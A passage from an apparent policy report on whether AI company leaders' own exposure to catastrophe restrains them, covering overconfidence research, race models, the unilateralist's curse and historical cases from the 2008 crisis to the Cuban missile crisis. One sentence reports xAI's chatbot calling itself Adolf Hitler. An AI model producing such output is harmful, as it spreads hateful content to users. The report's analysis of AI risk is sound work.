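Fast and others then ran five experiments to test whether the feeling costs people money (*Power and Overconfident Decision-Making*, 2012). The researchers asked participants to recall having power over someone in some experiments, measured how much power participants had at work in another, and assigned people to powerful or powerless roles in the last. Power made people overconfident, and they lost money as a result. The effect disappeared when participants weren't thinking about their power, or when the researchers made the powerful feel incompetent at the task.

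The prompts that ask people to recall having power are the weakest part of this research. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have questioned whether these results can be repeated. In their four experiments, the effect on confidence and other behavior shrank or even reversed when people struggled to think of an example. Studies of power that people really have are more relevant to a chief executive. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) combined experiments with evidence from workplaces and found that people with more power took less advice because they were surer of their own judgment. In the study that measured accuracy, they were also wrong more often.

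If this holds for AI companies, warnings from staff may carry less weight with more senior people. Marks's impression that senior staff at Anthropic are the most worried suggests that this hasn't happened there, at least with warnings that the danger is real. But a leader who believes in the danger can still ignore advice about how to handle it.

### How optimists reach the top

Leaders can be more overconfident than other people simply because of how they are selected, even if power doesn't change anyone. Ben-David and colleagues summarize an argument by the economists Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor that overconfident managers take large risks and then either rise to the top or lose their jobs, while more careful managers end up in the middle.

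This effect can be strong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 equally able managers are overconfident and take gambles with a 10% chance of spectacular success, while the other 900 take safer projects with a 1% chance. On average, 10 overconfident managers and 9 careful ones will succeed spectacularly. If a company picks its next chief executive at random from those who succeed, the chance of getting an overconfident one is more than half, although only a tenth of the managers were overconfident.

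In the online textbook chapter *Overconfidence*, Collins describes experiments in which people chose whether to enter a competitive market. Too few entered when the market looked difficult, because most people ranked themselves too low relative to others. Founders also choose whether to enter, so those who enter a hard field like AI may be people who think unusually well of themselves, though some may simply be better at it.

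People who choose leaders don't always favor the most confident candidate. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation seems very certain. Boards may behave similarly, since research reviewed by Malmendier and Tate found that companies were more likely to force out chief executives with very high or very low optimism than moderately optimistic ones. But other studies in their review found that overconfident executives produced more innovation, especially in competitive and innovative industries. An AI company may therefore have good commercial reasons to want an overconfident leader, even if it knows about the bias.

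Success then adds to the confidence that helped produce it, because people tend to credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck. Professional stock forecasters, for example, become more overconfident after a run of correct predictions. Some increase in confidence is justified, because success is evidence of skill. But the 10 overconfident stars in the example were no more skilled than the 90 who gambled and failed, and they may never hear from those 90.

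### Near misses

People can also mistake luck for safety. The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley study near misses, in which only chance prevents an accident. For a 2008 paper, they asked NASA staff and others to judge the manager of a fictional space mission who had skipped precautions. Participants rated him about as highly when luck saved the mission as when nothing went wrong, and much lower when the mission failed, although his decisions were the same in every case. In another exercise, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm. Those who learned that earlier rovers had come through such storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, even though everyone had the same figures for the chance of damage.

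A clean record is weak evidence of safety when accidents are rare. If a system has a 2% chance of causing disaster each time a company deploys it, ten deployments have an 82% chance of passing without one. Someone who initially thought the system was equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have this 2% risk should put the chance that it is safe at only 55% after ten deployments without a disaster. A near miss during those deployments should lower that figure, since a perfectly safe system would not nearly fail, but Dillon and Tinsley's participants treated near misses as part of the clean record.

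Shah's hope that people will fix the problems they see in weaker systems depends on developers reading near misses correctly. Dillon and Tinsley's results make that less certain but leave some hope, because people in their experiments did judge the manager harshly after an actual failure. Small failures that do visible damage may teach developers more than large ones avoided by luck.

### When overconfidence pays

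Overconfidence would probably be rarer if it always harmed the people who have it. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011), Dominic Johnson and James Fowler modeled a contest in which it can help. Two rivals each decide whether to claim a prize. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one takes the prize. Neither knows exactly how strong the other is, and each claims the prize only if it believes it is stronger. Johnson and Fowler found that overconfidence spreads through a population as long as the prize is large enough compared with the harm from fighting.

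The reason is that a weaker rival sometimes wins by bluffing without knowing it. Let q be the chance that the other side gives way, and w the chance of being the stronger if there is a fight. Claiming the prize is then worth

q × r + (1 − q) × (w × r − c).

If w is 1/4 and the other side never gives way, claiming is worthwhile only when r is more than 4 times c. If the other side gives way half the time, claiming is worthwhile when r is more than 0.8 times c. A contestant that correctly believed it was weaker would stay out and miss these chances, while an overconfident one would take them. A contestant that calculated expected utility would claim in the same cases without overestimating its strength, so the model explains why overconfidence might be common but doesn't show that it is wise.

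Johnson and Fowler argue that overconfidence is an advantage in contests where the prize is large and the possible loss is limited. Founding a company or raising money is such a contest, since a founder who fails can usually find another job. The same trait would harm someone deciding whether to deploy a system that might kill everyone, because the possible loss is enormous. But people become heads of AI companies by winning commercial contests, and they may bring the confidence that helped them win to the decision about deployment.

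### What this means for the heads of AI companies

None of these studies reports a separate result for people who run AI companies. The Longholder measure depends on reports that executives of listed American companies must file, and the data in *Behavioral CEOs* end in 2012, before the present AI race began. Applying the research to AI developers therefore assumes that they resemble other founders and executives.

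Collins warns that people often blame a leader's overconfidence after a disaster, though hardly anyone measured it beforehand. He adds that evidence of one kind of overconfidence is not evidence of another. If drivers think they are better than average, that doesn't show that an executive overestimated the value of a merger or that a developer underestimates the risk of catastrophe.

AI leaders' statements fit some kinds of overconfidence better than others. Huang's claim that there is "nothing there" to fear could be overprecision, since he leaves almost no room for being wrong. Legg's "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" is the opposite, a range far wider than most finance chiefs would give. Amodei's 10 to 25% is narrower, and if he is about as well calibrated as the finance chiefs were, the true risk could easily lie outside it. It could be higher or lower, because overprecise people are too sure of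 their estimates, whichever direction the error runs.

The research is better evidence that AI leaders will trust their own plans too much than that they will underestimate their own risk of dying. Founders overrated their businesses and executives held on to their stock options, but people in general overestimate their chance of dying soon. A developer could fear catastrophe as much as anyone, perhaps more than the evidence warrants, and still overrate their own ability to prevent it.

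## What happens when each competitor trusts itself most?

A developer who fears catastrophe but overrates their own ability to prevent it may race because of that fear. If they think a rival's system is more likely than theirs to kill everyone, winning the race will seem like the best way to stay alive.

This report's own calculation adapts the race model of Roussel and colleagues so that a company can be wrong about its own risk. As with the two equal countries, each company has a 50% chance of winning if both race, and a company that pauses alone has an 18% chance. Only a winner that raced can cause a catastrophe, and the probability that it does is 15%.

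Suppose that one company puts its own risk at 3% and its rival's at 15%, and expects the rival to race regardless. If it pauses, the rival wins 82% of the time, so the total risk is 0.82 × 15%, or 12.3%. If it races, the total seems to be 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 15%, or 9%. But if its own system is really as dangerous as the rival's, racing raises the risk:

| | As the company sees it | If both risks are 15% |
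|---|---|---|
| It pauses alone | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| It races | 9% | 15% |

C is again the loss from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely, and a safe defeat is worth 0. With accurate estimates, racing is better than pausing by 0.243 − 0.027 × C, which gives the earlier threshold of about 8.9 for pausing alone. The company that trusts itself thinks racing is better by 0.303 + 0.033 × C. The sign in front of C is now positive, so the worse this company thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it wants to race, and reminding its leaders that they would die too would strengthen that preference.

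Racing seems to reduce the danger whenever the company puts its own risk below about 9.5%, a little over a third less than the rival's, so the company doesn't have to think itself five times safer. Racing lowers the rival's chance of winning by 32 percentage points, which removes 4.8 points of risk, and adds half of the company's own risk.

Self-trust also makes a joint pause harder to keep. A company that judges itself accurately gains by breaking the pause only when C is below about 1.6, as before. A company that believes its own risk is 3% values breaking the pause at 0.82 × (0.97 − 0.03 × C) and keeping it at 0.5, so it expects to gain by breaking it whenever C is below about 12. A company that counts a catastrophe as 5 times as bad as victory is good (C = 5) would therefore keep the pause if it judged itself accurately, but break it if it believed its own risk was 3%.

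The threshold of 12 applies if the company cuts the same corners and gains the same speed as before, but thinks the result less dangerous. If it instead took more care and gained less speed, as the model would imply, the threshold would be about 3.3. When C is above 12, even the self-trusting company keeps to a joint pause, but it never pauses alone while the other races, however bad the catastrophe.

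### "Someone other than Google"

This kind of reasoning helped to start OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

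Musk distrusted Google too. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* quotes his complaint that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". In 2024 he sued Altman and OpenAI for abandoning the nonprofit mission, and at the 2026 trial he testified that OpenAI existed because of his quarrel with Page. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and settled on an open-source nonprofit.

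OpenAI's Charter expresses concern that the late stages of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes. But OpenAI itself became a new rival to Google, and then faced two new rivals of its own when former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and Musk launched xAI in 2023.

Anthropic has set out the argument most fully. In its constitution for its AI system, Claude, it calls its position "a calculated bet", in a passage that Lawfare quotes. If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. It applies the same idea to pausing in its February 2026 scaling policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. Anthropic argues there that if one developer paused while others went ahead without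 strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Futurism reports that Anthropic was explaining why it could not bind itself to rules its competitors didn't share.

Musk's case for xAI is less explicit. When xAI launched, Hagy (2023) described Musk and Altman as agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity, and racing each other for that reason to build a superintelligence that shares human interests. In court Musk said that nobody who hopes to profit from AI should control it, because it might then end up "killing us all", but he later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer implied Musk's worries about safety sharpened whenever someone else was in charge. The lawyer had an interest in implying this, but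 ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that the judge also remarked that "despite these risks" Musk was creating a company in exactly the same field.

Altman testified that Musk had wanted a controlling stake in OpenAI and wanted control to pass to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that Musk plans to appeal. The jury did not decide which of them would build AI more safely, because the judge had ruled that question out of the trial.

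"Better us than them" can be a claim about who would take better precautions or about who would hold power afterwards. Anthropic's argument is mostly about precautions, which is the belief used in the calculation above. Musk's email about Hassabis was about power. A developer who thinks a rival's success would bring a dictatorship may see little difference between losing the race and dying in a catastrophe, so fear of catastrophe would do less to restrain that developer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might reason this way about countries. Just as Cold War slogans ranked death above defeat by communism, officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

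### Who enters a race

Founders of AI companies probably trust themselves more than they trust their rivals, because people who think someone else would do the job better have less reason to start a company.

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) had participants choose whether to enter a market in which only the highest-ranked entrants made money. Their ranking depended on chance in some rounds and on skill in others. More people entered in the skill rounds, and they tended to expect a profit for themselves but losses for the other entrants. Entry was heaviest among people who had volunteered after hearing that skill would matter, and they seemed to overlook that the other participants had volunteered for the same reason.

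Those participants knew that the market was crowded and entered anyway, which resembles founding an AI company while warning that the AI race is dangerous. But the participants could lose only a little money, and each entrant's loss was separate. If an AI developer overestimated their own skill, they would share the resulting loss with the others.

Difficulty matters too, since people generally rank themselves below others on hard tasks. Cain, Moore and Haran (2013), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard one, then let each choose which to compete on for a prize. The 107 who chose the easy quiz could expect to win $2.52, compared with $5.09 for those who chose the hard one, because the easy contest was crowded. Ranking themselves too high against others influenced people's choices more than overestimating their own performance did. Cain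 and colleagues argue that a hard market attracts the minority who rank themselves above everyone else, sometimes correctly. That could explain why people at Anthropic think rivals are less responsible, even though making AI safe is presumably a hard task.

### What if one of them is right?

One developer may in fact be much safer than the rest. If a company's risk really is 3%, its rival's really is 15%, and the rival won't stop, then the company is right that racing lowers the total risk from 12.3% to 9%, even if its reasoning is self-serving.

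The company's confidence is poor evidence, though, because its rivals are confident too. Its good intentions aren't much better, since a sincere developer can still build a system nobody can control. More useful evidence would come from people who don't work for it. Outside testers could run the same tests on every company's systems and publish all the results. Companies could state in advance what a new system will and won't do, so others could count how often they were wrong. Staff at each company could also rank the other companies. Herodotus relates that after the battle of Salamis, each Greek commander voted himself the prize for merit, but most put Themistocles second. If staff at most AI companies ranked the same rival highest, that would be better evidence than the rival's opinion of itself.

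A record of keeping promises when doing so is against the developer's interests would help as well. Critics dispute that Anthropic has such a record. A post discussed in *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses its leaders of breaking or quietly weakening safety commitments and lobbying against strong regulation. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that Anthropic changes its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it can't meet them, and that it looks careful only because observers judge it against other AI companies. Both accounts are hostile, and neither systematically compares Anthropic's record with those of its rivals.

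A company that correctly judges itself safer than its rival may still increase the total risk by racing. If its true risk is 12% and its rival's is 15%, racing raises the total from 12.3% to 13.5%. To justify racing, the company would have to show that its risk is low enough, which is much harder than showing that it is lower than its rival's.

The company would also have to consider how its rivals respond. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Companies may behave differently from participants in a game, but a careful company that speeds up may similarly make its rivals less careful. If the rival's risk rose from 15% to more than about 21.5%, racing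 would increase the total risk even for a company whose own risk really was 3%.

A competitor can also be wrong to believe that a rival will go ahead regardless. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium atoms could set off an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, and this led to Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

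### The unilateralist's curse

Rotblat's story comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which shows that a group can take a harmful step too often even if nobody in it is selfish or overconfident. In the paper's model, any one of several actors can take a step that affects them all. Each actor estimates the step's value to everyone, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above 0. Whether the step is taken therefore depends on the highest estimate. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

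Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor takes the step only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five actors, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time. With twenty actors, at least one goes ahead 97% of the time.

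If each of the five is also overconfident and overrates the step by half a point, the chance that at least one takes it rises to 84%. However, the model assumes that the actors' errors are independent, while AI companies hire one another's staff and read the same research. If they all made the same error, five companies would be no more likely to take the step than one. For unbiased companies, the realistic figure is therefore somewhere between 16% and 58%.

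The same arithmetic applies to a pause that needs everyone's consent. If a pause is worth +1 to all five companies and each estimates its value with the same typical error, there is a 58% chance that at least one refuses. So the least worried company can take a dangerous step alone, and it can also block a pause.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. If the five actors followed a majority vote, they would take the harmful step only about 3% of the time. Actors who can't communicate could require a higher estimate before acting, because anyone about to act alone has probably made the largest error. Under the paper's assumptions, four actors do best if each goes ahead only when its estimate is above 1. That cuts the chance of taking a step with a value of −1 from 50% to 9%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that actors who allow for their own fallibility can largely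 avoid the curse, so it is not a flaw in collective action as such. But a developer who thinks their judgment is better than everyone else's will see little reason to make that allowance.

A different objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that even Bostrom and colleagues doubt whether history supports them. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of the people with access to them would presumably have disagreed. Acting alone turned out badly when Thomas Austin released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. The objection has force as a defense of whistleblowers and inventors, but much less as a defense of a step that could kill everyone, because the past successes came when the world could survive the failures.

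### Are the reckless too incompetent to matter?

The least careful company can do little harm if it lacks the skill to build dangerous AI. One might expect it to lack that skill, since a company that is careless about safety may be careless about everything else.

*If Anyone Builds It* cites examples from other industries. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's managers played down known flaws in a flight control system before two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies were and remain giants in highly competitive industries. In AI, xAI won a contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, while its most advanced chatbot was still calling itself Adolf Hitler.

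These examples show that a reckless company can be competitive, but not how often this happens. Reckless companies that failed early are easy to forget. A chatbot that praises Hitler may be evidence that its maker is careless, but not that its maker will ever build something able to kill everyone. Players who are behind tend to choose unsafe development, which gives the claim some support because it suggests that recklessness will be more common among weaker companies.

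But those players took risks because doing so could help them catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that unsafe AGI is faster and easier to build than safe AGI, so whoever abandons safety may build AGI first. Roussel and colleagues' model can show how much this speed advantage adds to the risk. Suppose a company starts so far behind that it would win only 12% of the time if both sides paused. It races while the leader pauses, with a 30% risk of catastrophe if it wins. If cutting corners gives it no extra speed, the total risk is under 4%. If speed increases with risk, as the model assumes, the company wins 73% of the time and the total risk is 22%.

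A weak company may therefore be harmless only as long as safety and speed go together. They sometimes do, because customers want systems that follow instructions, and a developer who skips the work of making them do so will have a worse product. But a company loses nothing by skipping precautions that only delay a release, unless something goes wrong.

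## Did personal danger restrain decision-makers in the past?

Bankers, engineers, scientists and heads of government have all made decisions that put their own fortune, country or life at risk. None of their situations exactly matches an AI developer's, but their behavior shows how much personal danger made them careful. Where it didn't, their behavior shows whether they misjudged the risk, accepted it, felt competition forced them to take it, or failed to act on what they believed.

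### Bankers who owned what they sold

Before 2008, American financial firms bought home loans, pooled them and sold investors securities backed by the repayments. When house prices fell, the losses nearly brought down the banking system. Alan Greenspan, who ran the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, from 1987 to 2006, had long argued that such firms needed little supervision because they would look after themselves. On October 23, 2008, he told a House of Representatives committee that those who had relied on lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders, "myself especially", were in "a state of shocked disbelief", according to the U.S. Congress record of the hearing. *Mr. Greenspan is shocked! Shocked!* (Bing, 2008) quotes his admission that he had "made a mistake in presuming" that self-interest made organizations the best protectors of their own shareholders. He said he had gone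 40 years or more with considerable evidence that his view was working, according to CBS News' *Alan Greenspan Speaks On The Financial Crisis*.

Greenspan gave two explanations for the failure. First, many firms believed they could sell the securities so fast that their own capital was never at risk, so they had no incentive to check the quality of the loans. Second, firms had used data from only the past two decades, which he called "a period of euphoria", in their risk models, and the world's most sophisticated investors wrongly thought the securities were a bargain. If incentives were the whole problem, self-interest would have worked as long as people bore the risk themselves, but bearing the risk would not have helped if they misjudged it.

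Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, separated the two explanations by looking at what mortgage-securities managers did with their own homes. They used the attendance list of a large 2006 industry conference to select 400 mid-level managers who traded or issued these securities, and compared them with 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't specialize in real estate. Public records showed every home the 1,200 people bought or sold between 2000 and 2010. A manager who earned bonuses by selling securities she knew to be bad would still have wanted to protect her own house, so she should have sold early or at least not bought more.

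In 2005, near the peak of the housing bubble, the managers gave up homes less often than the other two groups, at a rate of 2.4 per 100 homeowners, compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. They also bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones more often, at a rate of 12.1 per 100, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. Their extra buying was more pronounced in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York. Cheng and colleagues also estimated what each person would have earned on their homes and a notional cash account over the whole period. The managers earned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts, though their shortfall against the lawyers was smaller and could have been chance. Managers whose firms sold the securities did worse than those whose firms bought them, the opposite of what we would expect if the sellers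 had known they were passing on bad loans.

The managers' incomes rose during the boom, and people with more money buy bigger houses whatever they expect prices to do. But the managers didn't buy more cautiously relative to their incomes than the others did, and once the crash came they were quicker to sell the homes they had bought in 2004–2006. They seem to have expected both the prices and their bonuses to last. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see the rest of anyone's wealth, so some managers may have bet against housing in other ways. The managers also didn't take out subprime loans (loans to people with poor credit) themselves, so their home purchases are better evidence of what they thought of the housing market in general than of what they thought of the loans they handled. Bad incentives may also have distorted their beliefs, since people more easily believe what they are paid to believe.

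Having more to lose does not seem to have made bank chief executives more careful before the 2008 financial crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied 98 large American banks and had full data on the chief executives of 95. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth $35.6 million, about eight times a year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held more than $1 billion. Banks whose chiefs had more at stake did worse in the crisis. Between July 2007 and December 2008, a bank whose chief stood to gain or lose about 4.7 times as much from a given percentage change in the share price had a return 9.6 percentage points lower, after allowing for the bank's size and some other differences. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no clear relation with the return when they measured the stake as a share of the bank instead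 of in dollars, so the evidence that bigger stakes made things worse is weaker than the evidence that they didn't help.

These executives could have sold their shares before the crash, but more than three-quarters reported no sales. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no reported transactions that would have insured the executives against a fall in the share price. The executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, although the median loss was $5.1 million. Many had also kept options they could have exercised, which Malmendier and Tate treat as a sign of overconfidence.

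Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, in *The Wages of Failure*, object that the top executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers came out ahead over a longer period, even though both firms collapsed. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns took about $1.4 billion out of the firm in bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman took about $1 billion, far more than their holdings had been worth in 2000. This supports what *Bank Executive Compensation and Capital Requirements Reform* calls the Managerial Incentives Hypothesis, that pay led executives to take risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders. Someone who already has a fortune in cash can afford to gamble with the rest, so some of these executives may have accepted the risk. But that cash doesn't explain the mid-level managers' houses, or why the executives kept hundreds of millions of dollars in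 shares that they could have sold.

Competition also played a part. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, said that as long as the music was playing, his bank had to get up and dance. Fahlenbrach and Stulz allow that executives may have feared for their jobs if their banks didn't grow as fast as rivals. But competition between banks doesn't explain why anyone bought a second home in Los Angeles. Of the four diagnoses, only mistaken belief fits both what these people did at work and what they did with their own money.

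### The man who dived in his own submersible

Bankers could lose only money, and people may judge danger better when their lives depend on it. Yet Stockton Rush, the chief executive of the American company OceanGate, died with four others on June 18, 2023, when the company's submersible Titan imploded as he piloted it toward the wreck of the Titanic.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) calls the Titan disaster preventable. OceanGate had built the hull of carbon fiber glued to titanium ends, and never worked out how many dives it could survive. The company relied on sensors to warn of a weakening hull but didn't analyze their data properly. The sensors recorded a shift in the strain on the hull after an incident on dive 80, but OceanGate kept using the vessel until it imploded on dive 88. The Jerusalem Post reports that Titan repeatedly dived to about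 3,800 meters with a window rated for 650 meters.

Rush had been warned. OceanGate had retired an earlier hull in 2019 because of damage, and people outside the company had raised concerns. OceanGate's director of marine operations wrote a critical report, lost his job and filed a whistleblower complaint in 2018. The Coast Guard found that the company used firings and threats of firing to discourage others from speaking up. According to AP's *Final report released on submersible disaster that killed 5* (2025), Rush might have faced criminal charges had he survived, so he risked prosecution as well as death.

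Misjudgment best explains Rush's conduct. He presented Titan as indestructible, and people seldom board a vessel they expect to kill them. He may also have treated every safe dive as proof that the hull was sound, like the participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments who mistook near misses for successes. But his decision to board shows only that he thought the risk was worth taking, not that he thought it was small. The Coast Guard says he misrepresented the vessel's strength, which suggests that he told others more than he had grounds to believe. OceanGate was short of money, and he may have accepted some danger to keep it going.

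Like Rush, other people who build and pilot deep-sea submersibles risk their lives, but commercial submersibles had a strong safety record before Titan. The Coast Guard attributes that record partly to established rules for deep-sea vessels, which OceanGate avoided. No outside body had registered, certified or inspected Titan, while the others submitted their designs to engineers who had no stake in believing they were safe. Since all these people had the same reason to fear drowning, fear alone can't explain the difference in safety.

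### Could the first atomic bomb have ignited the air?

In the summer of 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb considered a danger more like the one at issue in AI. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and release enough energy to spread the reaction around the planet. Hans Bethe soon found this extremely unlikely, but Robert Oppenheimer took it seriously enough to travel to see Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago part of the project. Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir that accepting slavery under the Nazis would have been better than risking the end of humanity, and that he and Oppenheimer agreed not to build the bomb unless the calculations ruled the danger out.

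The number usually attached to this story appeared three years later, in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck wrote about her interview with Compton. She reported that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. To break even at that risk, he would have had to consider the end of the world about 333,000 times as bad as the bomb was good, compared with less than 9 times for someone who goes ahead at a 10% risk.

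There are good reasons to doubt the number. Compton's memoir describes a demand for certainty and mentions no such threshold. Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had misunderstood him, and that ignition was impossible rather than improbable. The physicists' surviving report on the question, written by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, gives no probability. It compares the energy that burning air would release with the energy it would lose as radiation, and concludes that the losses always exceed the gains. The report is from August 1946, a year after the first test, but earlier calculations had reached the same conclusion.

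The physicists couldn't have established a figure as low as three in a million anyway, because they might have made a mistake. If one in a thousand such calculations contained a serious error, and the air would ignite in one in a hundred of those cases, the risk from such errors alone would be ten in a million. Konopinski and his colleagues called further work highly desirable. American bomb designers did make a serious error in the Castle Bravo test of 1954. They overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, so the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted, and its fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

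Even without the number, this is a case of partial restraint. The physicists took a danger to everyone seriously, investigated it before the test, and by Compton's account were ready to stop. They went ahead because they came to believe that the risk was negligible, and they were right. But their problem was unusually easy to check, since known physics could nearly settle it on paper, and AI developers have no comparable calculation. The physicists were also checking their own work in secret, during a war, and they strongly wanted to find that there was no danger.

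### Leaders who knew they might lose

In 1941 Japan's leaders decided to attack the United States although they doubted that they could win. In 1940 Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would happen after that. In the summer of 1941, young officials and officers at a government institute simulated the war and forecast defeat. Hideki Tojo, then the army minister, heard their findings and answered that wars don't always go according to plan.

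Japan's leaders pressed on because of what they stood to lose by holding back. The United States had supplied most of Japan's oil and cut it off in the summer of 1941. Japan had about two years' worth in storage, and the Americans wanted its army out of China. In September Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly decline without an operation but might recover with a very dangerous one. Bostrom uses the same comparison for AI.

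The simple break-even formula counts stopping as 0, so it needs one change to cover this case. If holding back costs K, going ahead is better when

p < (G + K) / (G + L).

Suppose going ahead brings a gain of 1 if it succeeds and a loss of 9 if it ends in disaster. If holding back brings no loss, the break-even risk is 10%, as before. If holding back brings a loss of 5, the break-even risk rises to 60%. If holding back would be as bad as the disaster itself, no risk is too high. A leader who expects slow ruin from holding back can therefore accept a large chance of quick ruin without underestimating that chance.

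Acceptance explains much of Japan's decision, but the other diagnoses fit parts of it. The leaders misjudged Germany's chances and how soon the Americans would tire of a long war. Some navy leaders privately doubted that the war was winnable but didn't act on that belief, because they wouldn't say so openly. They had reason to be afraid, since officers had murdered a prime minister in 1932 and several senior statesmen in 1936. Emperor Hirohito later said that he had expected a coup if he vetoed the war. The immediate danger to these men came from backing down. The war killed around three million Japanese, and the Allies hanged Tojo in 1948.

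In October 1962, after American spy planes found the nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union had secretly put in Cuba, Fidel Castro thought an American attack was likely within one to three days. He wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union should never let them strike first with nuclear weapons, and should remove that danger forever, however terrible the solution. Khrushchev understood this as a proposal for a Soviet first strike, and replied that it would have started a world war in which Cuba would have been the first to burn. Castro answered that he had proposed a response to an invasion, not an unprovoked attack, and that the Cubans had known they would be annihilated.

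During the Cuban missile crisis, warning Castro that he would die too would have been useless, because he had already said he would. He expected an invasion to destroy his revolution and probably kill him, so holding back seemed to him nearly as bad as nuclear war. He was willing to sacrifice other people's lives as well, but the missiles were under Soviet command. In 2010 he told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that, knowing what he now knew, it had not been worth it.

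### Stepping back from nuclear war

John F. Kennedy and Khrushchev faced the same danger as Castro and stepped back. Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb the missile sites, but he chose a naval blockade, which left Khrushchev time to reconsider. On October 28 Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public US promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Both men had spoken and written of their horror of nuclear war, and neither seems to have doubted that it could reach his own country. This is probably the clearest case of leaders holding back from a catastrophe they would share.

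The Cuban missile crisis also shows that fear, which led both leaders to back down, hadn't stopped them from running an enormous risk first. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen reported that the president put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Khrushchev had created the danger by sending the missiles, and Kennedy increased it by insisting on their removal. Neither leader had full control of events. The Americans didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba had about a hundred smaller nuclear weapons. On October 27, the captain of a Soviet submarine that American ships were harassing reportedly wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it, although the accounts rest on recollections from decades later.

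No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation, the starting point for theories of deterrence, is only part of the reason. The United States had the only bombs until 1949 and didn't use them again. It also didn't use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, where its enemies had none of their own. The danger of drawing in the Soviet Union may have mattered in those wars, as did moral revulsion and the reaction of allies.

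The record also does not show that the danger is small. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1% in each of the 81 years since 1945, there would still have been a 44% chance of no use at all. The governments that refrained from using nuclear weapons kept building them, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000. For an AI developer, building the most capable system may itself be the dangerous step, so restraint only in how it is used might come too late.

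### The biologists who stopped

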